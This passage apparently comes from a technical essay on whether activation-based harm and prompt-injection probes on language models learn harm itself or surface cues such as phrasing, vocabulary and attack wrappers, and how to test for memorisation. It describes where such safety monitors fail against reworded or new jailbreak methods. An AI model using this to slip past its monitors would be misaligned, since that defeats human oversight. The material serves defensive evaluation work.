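Discarding data helped more in another experiment, which trained image networks to recognise blonde hair when hair colour was correlated with gender. A large network trained on 3.4% of the data, selected so that all groups were the same size, had an error of 15.1% on the worst group, compared with 25.6% for a small network trained on all the data with reweighting. The equivalent for a harm probe would be to drop most of the old texts that share a misleading cue, but the probe might then miss some of the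 attacks among them.

### Phrasing mistaken for harm

These models show how a probe could learn the wrong feature. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether harm probes do this. They trained a support vector machine, which they treat as a linear classifier, to separate a harmful dataset from an ordinary one using the model's last-layer activation at each prompt's last token. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

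That result counts against string memorisation, because the held-out prompts were not in the training data. These probes had learned something that carried over to new texts from the same source, but it could be either harm or another feature those texts shared.

A test on other datasets suggests the latter. Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven models, using Alpaca as the ordinary dataset and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful one. The probes detected between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. A badly placed threshold cannot fully explain these low detection rates. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of harmless prompts from Dolly, another ordinary dataset, than of harmful requests from HarmBench.

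One likely cause is the format of the texts. Probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions did worst on HarmBench, never detecting more than 7.5% of its requests. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, so a probe could fit the training data by treating questions as harmful, and would then miss harmful instructions.

Wang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on counts of words and short phrases rather than activations. The accuracy of these classifiers on held-out prompts from the same datasets ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. This shows that vocabulary is enough to separate the datasets, but not that the probes relied on it.

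To find out what the probes relied on, the team had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased these cleaned requests. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for probes trained with Alpaca as the ordinary dataset. For the cleaned and paraphrased requests, the correct verdict is "harmless".

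| Model | Harmful dataset | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned, then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

Across four harmful datasets and two ordinary ones, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned requests. Most of these false alarms disappeared when only the phrasing changed, so the phrasing must have caused them. In the illustration's terms, the probes had learned f.

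The experiment does not show that the probes had learned nothing about u. To show that, Wang and colleagues would also have had to paraphrase the harmful originals and check whether the probes still flagged them. If detection had stayed high, the probes would have been responding to harm as well as to phrasing. The cleaned requests are also very close copies of the harmful ones, often differing by only a word or two, and GPT-4o had instructions to choose similar-sounding replacements. The probes may therefore have raised some of the false alarms because the requests resembled individual training texts, rather than because they shared a general style.

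The result was much the same in other set-ups. Logistic regression and a small neural network also classified only 23% to 30% of cleaned requests correctly, and probes on early or middle layers did about as badly on AdvBench as those on the last layer. Whether the model had been through safety training made little difference.

Alarming words also set off the probes. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmful-sounding but harmless prompts, even though they had been trained on XSTest. Training on prompts in which such words appear in both classes may therefore not be enough to prevent false alarms. A probe can also pick up the topic of a text. The early-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* separated two harmless collections of text from each other (AUROC 0.866) better than it separated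 harmful from harmless prompts (0.643).

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset. So the models could recognise harm, but the probes were not using that ability. One possible explanation is that a harm direction exists and the training data failed to single it out. Another is that answering a question about harm involves computation that the model doesn't do when it only reads a request, in which case there would have been no better signal for the probe to find.

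### Transfer to new attack methods

Wang and colleagues used plainly worded requests with no wrapper. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) studied disguised requests in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They built a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and trained probes on the activation of each prompt's last token.

These probes predict whether an attack will get a harmful answer, rather than whether the request is harmful. Every prompt in the dataset is based on a harmful request, so the probes had to learn what separates successful attacks from failed ones.

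When the test prompts came from the same attack methods as the training prompts, probe accuracy was at least 70% on all five models and above 80% on three. Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each method. The linear probes' average accuracy fell to 41% on Qwen-2.5-7B, 47% on Gemma-7B, 62% on Llama-3.1-8B and 64% on Llama-3.2-3B, but was 79% on Ministral-8B. These averages appear to include one probe trained with no method held out, so the true figures for new methods may be slightly lower.

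More complex probes did not solve the problem, so it is not specific to linear classifiers. Average accuracy was 48% to 76% for small transformers and 51% to 74% for small neural networks with one hidden layer.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attack methods work through different features. That fits the claim that probes learn attack families, but another explanation is possible. Some methods succeed much more often than others, so a probe can do well by detecting which method was used and predicting its usual result. On a new method, such a probe might classify nearly every prompt the same way. Its accuracy would then depend on how often that method succeeds, and could easily fall below 50%.

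Either way, findings about these probes may not apply to harm probes. All 10,800 attempts involve harm, so a probe could detect it in every one and still be unable to predict which will succeed. The study is better evidence about g than about a, because it suggests that much of what a probe can learn from a set of attacks is specific to particular methods. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there might be universal features that their probes did not find.

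### Hard examples in adversarial training

Research on image classifiers suggests that the examples a classifier finds hardest can be the least useful for training, whereas the optimistic view treats missed attacks as the most useful. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, studied adversarial training, in which a program slightly alters each training image so that the current network is likely to misclassify it, and the network then trains on the altered image. This is much like the retraining loop, except that the network is attacked at every training step and can change all its weights.

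Researchers ranked the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, by how often networks had misclassified them during training. A network trained on the full set classified attacked versions of the 5,000 hardest images with up to 100% accuracy, while a network trained without those images got none of them right. Networks did well on the 5,000 easiest images even without training on them. Classifying the hard images correctly therefore depended on having trained on those same images, which is memorisation.

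Memorising the hardest images also made the network slightly worse at resisting attacks on other images. Removing the 10,000 hardest images from training raised accuracy on attacked test images from 51.8% to 53.4%, whereas removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.7%. However, removing the hardest reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 87.2% to 84.7%. A network trained only on the 10,000 hardest images had 8.7% accuracy on attacked images, below the 10% expected from guessing.

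Lee and colleagues explain this with a model in which hard examples lack the feature that stays predictive under attack. The network can fit these examples only by using fragile features and another that helps on the training examples but not on new ones. For a harm probe, the equivalent of a hard example is an attack with *a* = 0.

But a probe may miss an attack simply because its training data contained nothing similar, and a dozen more attacks of the same kind could make that attack easy to learn. The hardest images in CIFAR-10, by contrast, stayed hard throughout training, even alongside thousands of others from the same class. The difference between 0% and 100% also partly reflects how Lee and colleagues chose the images, since they picked the ones that networks kept getting wrong. Their finding applies best to attacks that a probe still misses after training on others from the same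 family. If a developer adds those attacks to the training data, the probe may learn to catch little beyond them.

### What retraining might change

The main reply to Wang and colleagues and to Kirch and colleagues is that neither group retrained a probe on its own failures. This reply is stronger against Wang. Wang's probes learned phrasing because nothing in their training data made phrasing a poor predictor of harm. A careful round of retraining would add the cleaned requests that they wrongly flagged, labelled "harmless". When Kale and Vishwanath added harmless look-alikes and clean twins to the training data of prompt-injection probes, false alarms on both fell sharply. Wang's results come from probes that had not been retrained, so they don't show how much the probes would improve after several rounds.

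The reply does not help a developer who adds only missed attacks to the training data. A search for missed attacks will never find harmless requests with suspicious phrasing, because those are false alarms. Each round therefore adds harmful texts in their wrappers but no harmless texts in the same wrappers. In the illustration, this is why a harmless text in a known wrapper scored 0.88.

The reply is weaker still against Kirch and colleagues, because each of their probes had trained on nine different methods, the kind of variety that retraining is supposed to provide, and most still did poorly on the tenth. An optimist can answer that nine methods are too few, or that nobody chose them by looking for the probe's mistakes. The more serious objection is that the probes were predicting whether an attack would succeed rather than whether a prompt was harmful. Repeating the experiment with the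 same 35 methods, a harmless counterpart for each attack and labels for harmfulness would remove that objection.

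## How to tell memorisation from learning the concept

A probe can score highly on an attack it was trained on by memorising the text, learning the attack's wrapper or learning something about harm. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the training data, the labels, the test texts or the model that supplies the activations, and see how this affects the score.

### Refitting without one attack

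The most direct test for memorisation is to remove one attack from the training data, refit the probe and check whether it still catches that attack. Vitaly Feldman turned this test into a definition in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). For a training example with text x and label y,

memorisation score = P(correct on x after training on all the data) − P(correct on x after training on all the data except this example)

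The probabilities account for any randomness in training, such as the starting weights. A score near 1 means the classifier gets the example right only if it has trained on it, while a score near 0 means training on the example makes no difference.

If a probe's loss has a single lowest point, its training has no such randomness, so each probability is 0 or 1. Comparing the probe's scores with and without the attack is more informative, because it shows how much the attack lowers the score.

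If the probe minimises squared error instead of the logistic loss, a formula gives the left-out score without any refitting. It uses the text's leverage h, which is the amount by which the text's own fitted score rises when its label rises by 1. Leverage lies between 0 and 1. Let s be the score that the text would get from a probe fitted without it, and suppose the developer keeps the text but changes its label from y to s. The probe fitted without the text already gives it a score of s, so the relabelled text adds no error and that probe is still the best fit. But changing the label by s − y also changes the fitted score by h(s − y). Hence

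s = fitted score + h(s − y)

and solving for s gives

left-out score = (fitted score − h·y)/(1 − h)

Two attacks with y = 1 might both have a fitted score of 0.95. If the first has a leverage of 0.9, its left-out score is 0.05/0.1 = 0.50, so nearly half of its fitted score came from its own label. If the second has a leverage of 0.1, its left-out score is 0.85/0.9 = 0.94, so the probe would have caught it without training on it.

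Without a penalty, the leverages of the training texts add up to the number of values the probe fits, so a probe with 4,097 fitted values and 5,050 training texts has an average leverage of 0.81. The penalty lowers the average. If an unpenalised probe can fit any labelling of its training texts, every leverage is 1 and the formula becomes 0/0, so the developer has to refit the probe.

The formula is only approximate for a logistic probe, but actually refitting the probe takes little compute because the activations stay the same. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) cut training time by a factor of 720 by retraining only a linear classifier on an image network's stored features.

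If the probe has memorised strings, most attacks should score far lower when they are left out of retraining. High scores on left-out attacks are evidence against string memorisation, but they do not show that the probe has learned the concept of harm. In the earlier illustration with 100 attacks from one family, each attack would still score about 0.98 when left out, while an attack from a new family would score 0.10.

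### When a high memorisation score is harmless

Feldman argues that when a dataset contains many rare kinds of example, each represented only once or twice, a classifier can get those kinds right only by memorising the examples. Feldman and Zhang tested this on images. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% samples of the data, and scored how far each image was memorised by comparing networks that had trained on it with networks that had not. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

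The benefit came from training images that closely resembled the test images. In CIFAR-100, a smaller collection, some training images strongly affected accuracy on particular test images. Removing them lowered accuracy on those test images from 72% to 45%.

The first attack from a new family, like a rare photograph, resembles nothing else in the training data, so the probe may have to memorise it. Doing so may help the probe detect close variants. A high memorisation score on the first few attacks from a family is therefore not a concern. The score should fall as more attacks from that family are added to the training data. If it does not, the probe is fitting each attack separately.

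Some high scores come from labelling errors. Feldman and Zhang found that the highest-scoring images were a mixture of unusual and mislabelled ones, so a developer should recheck the labels of the highest-scoring attacks before drawing any conclusion about the probe.

Feldman and Zhang found little memorisation in linear classifiers, but this result may not apply to harm probes. When they trained whole networks on CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25. When they retrained only the final linear layer on fixed features, just 38 did. The network that produced those features had already trained on the same images and labels, and they conclude that most of the memorisation had happened there. A monitored language model, by contrast, has not trained on the probe's labels. The linear classifiers also had about 17 training images for every feature, whereas a harm probe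 may have barely more training texts than weights.

### Near-duplicates

Attacks often arrive in near-identical copies, which can let memorisation pass the leave-one-out test. Suppose the training data contain two copies of an attack, each with a fitted score of 0.95 and a leverage of 0.45. Leaving out one copy gives (0.95 − 0.45)/0.55 = 0.91, which looks like learning. Leaving out both gives 0.50, because together they have a leverage of 0.9. *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (2023) therefore writes Feldman's score for a set of examples removed together.

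A developer can decide which attacks belong together by measuring how much removing one from the training set lowers the probe's score on another. Feldman and Zhang call this influence. In their image data, pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session.

The groups should not be too large either. If the developer removes every attack added in the latest round and refits from scratch, they get back the old probe, which by definition missed all of those attacks. The group then gets the highest possible memorisation score, whatever the new probe has learned.

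### Random labels

Another approach is to measure how well a probe learns a task that it can only solve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus accuracy on this control task.

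A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did almost equally well on the real tags, but the network could have done so largely by memorising words. Linear probes can also memorise a good deal, since this one got 71.2% of the random tags right.

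When a harm probe is tested with random labels, each label has to belong to something that recurs in the test data. If every text gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new texts, and a good fit to the training texts only confirms the spare capacity already expected from Cover's theorem. A developer could instead write 200 requests in ten wordings each, give each request a random label shared by all its wordings, train the probe on five of the wordings and test it on the other five. A high test score would show that the probe can recognise individual requests.

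Even then, the control shows only what the probe could memorise, not what it learned from the real labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. That inference is too strong for harm probes. If most of the role play in the data is harmful, a probe that flags all role play would score well on the real labels and badly on random ones. It would then have high selectivity without having learned anything about harm.

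Later work also questions what the control score measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is artificial, since the best model for it memorises a tag for each known word and guesses the most frequent tag for the rest. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran control tasks on a model with random weights and found much lower accuracy than on the trained model. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe's capacity, so selectivity is an unreliable way to compare probes on different layers or models. Hewitt and Liang had already reported a possible example. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

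A more useful version of the control tests for a specific suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which of a model's hidden states lead to success on a task. Success rates vary with a state's position in the text, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between a state and its label. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

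For a harm probe, the equivalent is to shuffle the harmful and harmless labels within each wrapper. A probe trained and tested on the shuffled labels can still use the wrapper to predict them, but not the harm. If the probe trained on the real labels does no better, it has probably learned only wrappers. The test needs harmless texts in every wrapper, because shuffling leaves the labels unchanged in a wrapper that contains only attacks, and no comparison can then separate the wrapper from the harm.

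Controls can also help interpret the angle between two probes' directions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared the harm direction with 38 directions built from irrelevant labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation, which here meant training the base models further on a stronger model's reasoning, turned the irrelevant directions about as much as the harm direction, so a turn of 30° to 35° was ordinary for those models. A developer who sees w turn after retraining could run a similar check by adding 50 ordinary texts instead of 50 attacks and measuring how far w turns.

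### Clean twins and look-alikes

A probe cannot use a cue that appears in both an attack and its matching clean example to rank one above the other. Kale and Vishwanath's study of prompt-injection probes shows how much an ordinary test, without such pairs, can miss. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does tasks in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications.

The usual test compares the moment when the agent has just read an injection with other moments from attacked runs. The standard probes had AUROCs between 0.97 and 1.00 on this test. But a classifier given only seven numbers about the conversation, such as the step count and the length of the latest tool output, reached 0.91 to 0.98 without access to the model's activations or the text. When the comparison was with matching moments in clean runs, taken from the same point in the same task, that classifier's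 AUROC dropped to between 0.65 and 0.75.

The next table gives medians over six models. The first two probes used the same training data but different fitting methods. The third used the same method as the second, but its training data also included clean twins, harmless look-alikes and plainly worded attacks.

| Applications | Probe | AUROC, attacks against twins | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
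|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Standard probe | 0.87 | 80% | 98% |
| Seen in training | Different fitting method | 0.92 | 59% | 95% |
| Seen in training | Same method, added examples | 0.98 | 17% | 11% |
| New | Standard probe | 0.90 | 70% | 94% |
| New | Different fitting method | 0.91 | 39% | 81% |
| New | Same method, added examples | 0.92 | 6% | 10% |

In applications seen during training, the added examples reduced false alarms and improved the ranking of attacks above their clean twins. In new applications, false alarms fell proportionally more, but the AUROC against twins rose by only 0.01. Much of that fall in false alarms came from the probe giving lower scores overall, which also explains why it missed more of the plainly worded attacks there. The median does not show how widely results differed between models. With thresholds set to flag 5% of clean twins in new applications,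 the standard probe caught 30% of attacks on Gemma-4-31B and the retrained probe caught 82%, but on one of the two Nemotron models the share fell from 59% to 54%.

The position of the harmless examples in the conversation also mattered. In seen applications, adding twins alone cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of harmless moments from elsewhere in the conversations cut them only to 45%. A developer who adds random harmless traffic after each round can expect a smaller benefit than one who writes a twin for each attack.

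Training on look-alikes reduced the probe's reaction to one particular format more than its general tendency to react to format. All the look-alikes in training used one injection template. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other templates, the probe trained with the added examples flagged 49% of them in seen applications, compared with 11% in the template it had trained on. A developer who trains on twins or look-alikes therefore needs to test on a kind that was not in the training data.

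A probe can also pass the twin test by learning which words attacks use. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple word-count classifier on the same expanded data, and it separated attacks from their twins at least as well as the probe did (AUROC 0.99 in both settings). An attack differs from its twin in the injected text, which contains stock phrases that a word counter can learn. In seen applications, the attacks even reuse the same bank account number or email address. In new applications, however, the classifier flagged none of the plainly worded attacks at the default threshold, while the probe caught more than half.

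The same problem arises with harm probes, because removing the harm from a request usually removes its most alarming words. A probe could tell an attack about a bomb from its harmless twin about bread just by detecting the word "bomb". The test therefore also needs harmless texts that keep the alarming words, such as XSTest's question about killing a Python process. If a probe ranks attacks above both kinds of harmless text, it is detecting either harm itself or a cue that neither kind controls for.

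### Classifiers that cannot know what harm is

A word-count classifier trained on the same examples as a harm probe can serve as a baseline for it. If the classifier does as well as the probe on a test set, that test set offers no evidence that the probe detects more than vocabulary. A probe trained on a model with random weights gives a similar baseline, because the model's activations reflect which tokens are in a text but no learned information about their meaning.

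Maruyama and Pace studied when a harm direction appears in Olmo 3 7B, an open language model, using 39 checkpoints from initialisation to the finished chat model. For each of seven types of harm, they computed the direction from the average activation on harmless prompts from Alpaca to the average activation on 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. They then used each direction as a probe on new prompts from the same two sources. Near initialisation, before the model had learned anything useful about language, the AUROC was already about 0.9.

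Even an untrained network gives each token its own random vector, so a linear probe can learn which words go with which label. To reduce the overlap in vocabulary with the training prompts, Maruyama and Pace had a language model paraphrase the test prompts. In early checkpoints, the AUROC for some types of harm fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy it stayed close to its maximum even at initialisation, so the paraphrasing must have left some other cue. The chat model's AUROC on the paraphrased prompts was high, as expected if it had learned something about harm, but a cue that works at initialisation may still contribute at the end of training.

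The most informative test paired harmful requests with the cleaned versions from *False Sense of Security*, which keep the original phrasing. The untrained model scored near chance, and the AUROC rose during training. When Maruyama and Pace used the paraphrased versions instead, early checkpoints scored high again. Only the harmless requests had been paraphrased, so the paraphraser's style could be used to tell them from the harmful ones. Anyone who rewrites the texts on one side of a test should rewrite the other side in the same way.

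The study is also relevant to the claim that different kinds of harm share a direction. The seven directions stayed related but distinct throughout training, with privacy furthest from the others. Much of this pattern was already visible at initialisation, before any training, so that part could only have come from the texts. This strengthens the suspicion that some of the agreement between Shah and colleagues' 55 probes came from their texts.

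*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared harm probes with text-only classifiers on XSTest, holding out each group of harmless prompts together with the harmful prompts that use the same alarming words. Probes on four base models had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, which counts short sequences of characters.

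On prompts from OR-Bench, which other researchers wrote by a different method, the text-only classifier fell to 0.640, while the probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840. Most of the probes' lead over the classifier disappeared for Llama-3.1-8B, but nearly all of it remained for Qwen2.5-32B. The false-alarm rates of 29% to 42% mentioned earlier also came from OR-Bench. At the same threshold, the four probes flagged 59% to 81% of its toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Using only Alpaca instructions as the harmless examples would have made these probes look far better than they are.

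Neither baseline shows what a probe relies on. If the word-count classifier scores 0.98, a probe that detects harm and one that detects words could both score 0.99, so the developer needs a harder test set to distinguish them. A probe that scores far above the baseline may still not be detecting harm. It could be using word order, tone or topic, which activations also carry and word counts represent poorly or not at all.

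The baselines are more useful if the developer refits them after every round on the same expanded data as the probe. If adding the new attacks raises a word-count classifier's score on held-out texts as much as it raises the probe's, the probe's improvement probably came from vocabulary.

### Leaving out whole source texts

Researchers often make many examples from each original text by rewording it or adding material around it. If they then split these examples at random, versions of the same text end up in both the training and test sets, and a probe can score well on the test set by recognising the original.

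Rupa and Andy (2026) give an extreme example in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, which uses probes to detect whether a language model has memorised passages such as the MIT software licence, rather than to detect harm. They paired each memorised passage with an altered version that the model had not memorised. A probe trained to separate one such pair scored 1.000 on every model they tested because it had learned the tokens of the two passages.

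They solved this by holding out every version of a passage at once. They put each of 24 neutral openings in front of each passage and its altered version, making 48 versions per passage. They then trained a probe on all the passages except one, tested it on the 48 versions of the remaining passage, and repeated this for every passage. The probe therefore had to rely on something that memorised passages have in common.

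They compared the results with two baselines. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50% accuracy, as expected. For the other baseline, probes were trained to separate the altered versions from a second set of altered versions, none of them memorised. In the middle layers, accuracy on this supposedly meaningless task reached roughly 70% on GPT-2 Medium and 80% on Mistral-7B. Against the shuffled-label baseline alone, those accuracies would have looked like a real finding. Averaged over layers, the real probes beat the harder baseline by 0.19 to 0.35 on the three models.

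Even that gap partly reflects the texts themselves. A version of the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M with random weights cannot have memorised anything, yet its average gap was 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model. The random model probably shows a gap because both sets in the harder baseline consist of altered texts, so the baseline cannot measure the difference between an original and an edited passage. But the random model's gap was largest in the first layer and disappeared by the last, while the trained model's gap peaked at 0.643 in the fourth of six layers.

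A developer could use the same design for harm probes, keeping all versions of a request and its harmless counterpart on the same side of the train-test split. The harder baseline would be a second probe trained to separate two sets of harmless rewrites made in different ways. If that probe scores 0.8, a harm probe's 0.85 is much weaker evidence that it has learned the concept of harm, because it could be detecting how the requests were rewritten.

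Leaving source texts out of training shows whether a probe has memorised particular requests, but not whether it relies on a feature common to all the sources, such as AdvBench's final full stops or phrases often used by the language model that wrote the attacks. To test for such features, the developer has to leave out the whole dataset, generator or attack family.

Larger groups also leave fewer independent tests. Three hundred attacks from six families provide only six tests of performance on a new family, so one unusual family can change the average a lot. The usual confidence intervals understate this uncertainty because the probes in different folds share most of their training data. In the XSTest experiment, any two of the eight folds shared six of their seven training groups.

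### Which test detects which fault

In this table, a test detects a fault if a probe with that fault would do clearly worse on it than a probe that had learned the concept of harm.

| Test | Detects string memorisation? | Detects surface cues? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training attacks | No | No |
| Accuracy on new texts from the same dataset | Yes, unless near-copies are on both sides of the split | No |
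| Refitting without one attack | Yes, if its near-duplicates are removed too | No |
| Leaving out whole source texts | Yes | Only cues confined to one source |
| Random labels for each text or request | No; shows only what the probe could memorise | No |
| Labels shuffled within each wrapper | Yes, if the test texts are new | Yes, for wrappers that contain both harmful and harmless texts |
| Clean twins and look-alikes | Yes, if they match held-out attacks | Yes, for cues that they share with the attacks |
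| Word-count classifier or untrained model as a baseline | No | Mainly vocabulary, and only where the baseline scores low |

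## What held-out reworded attacks can and cannot show

A reworded test keeps the attack in the training data and changes the test text, unlike refitting the probe without that attack, which changes only the training data. The new text makes the same request by the same method in different words, so a probe that has memorised strings should miss it. Language models can write such texts easily, but the result depends heavily on how the developer builds the test set.

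### Building the test set

The developer randomly divides the original attacks into two groups before rewording any of them. The first group goes into the training data and the second stays out. Splitting first keeps all versions of an attack in the same group.

Rewording both groups gives four detection rates. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
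| Attacks in the training data | 99% | 74% |
| Attacks kept out of training | 80% | 72% |

Rewording lowers detection by 25 points for attacks the probe trained on and by 8 points for attacks it had not trained on. The probe cannot have memorised the second group, so about 8 points of the 25-point loss come from the rewordings being harder to detect, or less harmful, than the originals. Memorisation is the most likely explanation for the other 17. Training on an attack also did little to help the probe detect its rewordings, since it caught 74% of them, compared with 72% for attacks it had never trained on.

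Many developers also add rewordings to the training data. Those should come only from the first group, and a different model should write the test set, because each language model has characteristic phrasing that a probe can learn. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) trained a detector for malicious sentences in the documents that AI agents read. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote their training paraphrases, three in each of seven styles, and a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the attacks in their hardest test.

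The next step is to check that each rewording is still harmful. Liu and colleagues told the rewriter to preserve the attacker's goal, and discarded malformed and duplicate outputs. That instruction is not enough for testing a harm probe, because a rewriter can soften a request until it is harmless, and the probe's correct verdict then counts as a miss. A person or a second model should judge each rewording without seeing the probe's score. In studies that measure whether an attack works, a softened rewording instead makes the defence look better, because it fails as an attack.

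Rewriters also sometimes change only a few words, so the developer should drop any rewording that is too close to a training text, judged by shared word sequences or by similarity of embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning). The developer should check harmless prompts the same way. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) audited 18 public datasets and found an exact-duplicate rate of 10.5% across them, with all the duplicates being harmless prompts. Even after near-duplicates are removed, a rewording that shares no phrase with the original may keep its rarest noun, such as the name of a chemical, and a probe could have memorised that noun. Testing the probe on harmless texts that contain the same nouns would reveal this.

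The developer should fix the whole set before the first refit, so that the results of early rounds cannot influence which rewordings stay in.

Finally, the same rewriter should reword the harmless prompts, to avoid the problem that Maruyama and Pace found with one-sided paraphrasing. Evaluations should report the false-alarm rate on reworded harmless prompts alongside the detection rate on reworded attacks. If a probe flags 90% of the attacks and 60% of the harmless prompts, it is probably responding mostly to signs of the rewording.

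### Keeping only the rewordings that beat the old probe

Keeping only the rewordings that the old probe misses biases the comparison with the new probe, even though those rewordings look like the attacks that matter.

Suppose a developer has 100 rewordings. Any version of the probe would catch 50 and miss 30. The other 20 lie so close to the boundary that each refit catches about half of them, more or less at random. The old probe catches 60. The developer keeps the 40 it missed, which are the 30 that any version would miss and 10 of the borderline ones.

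Now suppose the refit teaches the probe nothing useful and only shifts its decision boundary at random. The new probe, like the old one, catches 60 of the 100 attacks, but these include about 5 of the 40 that the developer kept. Detection on those 40 seems to have risen from 0% to 12.5%. The old probe scored zero on this set because the developer kept only the attacks it missed, so changing the weights could not lower the score.

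The same filter also keeps rewordings that are no longer harmful. Suppose a rewriter removes the harm from 10 of 100 rewordings, and the old probe flags 72 of the 90 that are still harmful and 1 of the 10 that are not. The filter keeps the texts the probe did not flag, which are 18 harmful and 9 harmless ones. The share of texts wrongly labelled harmful rises from a tenth to a third, so a perfect probe would score 67%. A developer who did not recheck the labels might blame the shortfall on memorisation.

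The simplest remedy is to keep every valid rewording and score both probes on all of them. If the developer wants to focus on attacks that the old probe misses, the fair comparison is between the retrained probe and a control probe refitted on the same number of ordinary harmful texts instead of attacks. In the example, the control would also catch about 5 of the 40.

### What passing and failing mean

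If a probe catches most rewordings of its training attacks and flags few reworded harmless prompts, its detection of those attacks does not depend on their exact strings. Nothing stronger follows, because every rewording keeps the original's request and method, and usually its wrapper, and the probe could be responding to any of these. In the earlier illustration with harm, family and string, the probe trained on 100 attacks from one family caught reworded attacks but missed attacks from new families.

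A probe may fail on reworded attacks for several reasons. It may have memorised strings, or the rewording may have removed the harm. The rewording may also have removed a cue that the whole family shared, such as a stock opening sentence. A probe that relied on that sentence has learned a feature of the family rather than memorised single texts. Adding rewordings to the training data should help with memorised strings, but a probe that relies on a shared opening needs harmless training texts that begin the same way.

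The four detection rates help separate these explanations. If the probe memorised its training attacks, rewording lowers detection only for those attacks, but if rewording removed the harm or the attack family's cues, detection falls for attacks outside the training data too. If detection falls in both groups and the judges confirm that the rewordings are still harmful, the most likely explanation is that rewording removed a cue or that the monitored model understands the new wording less well.

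### Why 100 rewordings may count as 18

Suppose a probe catches 92 of 100 reworded attacks. If the 100 attacks were independent, the standard error of the catch rate would be √(0.92 × 0.08/100), or about 2.7 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error would be about 5 points.

But suppose the developer made the 100 by rewording ten attacks ten times each. The probe's results on the ten versions of an attack tend to be similar, because the versions share a request and a method. Let ρ be the correlation between the results for two rewordings of the same attack. If ρ is 0.5 and the probe misses one version, the chance that it misses another version of that attack is 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.92, or 54%, compared with 8% for a version of an unrelated attack.

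To see what this does to the margin, let p be the detection rate and m the number of rewordings per attack. Each result has variance p(1 − p), and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs within an attack adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The number caught for one attack therefore has variance

m·p(1 − p)·[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The bracket is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance, and survey statisticians call it the design effect. Dividing the number of texts by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent texts that would give the same precision:

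effective sample = 100/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 100/5.5 ≈ 18

The standard error rises to 6.4 points and the 95% margin to about 12. A symmetric margin fits poorly here because 92 plus 12 is more than 100. The Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100, runs from about 71% to 98%, compared with 85% to 96% for 100 independent texts.

More rewordings of the same attacks barely help. The next table keeps ρ at 0.5.

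| Attacks | Rewordings of each | Texts | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
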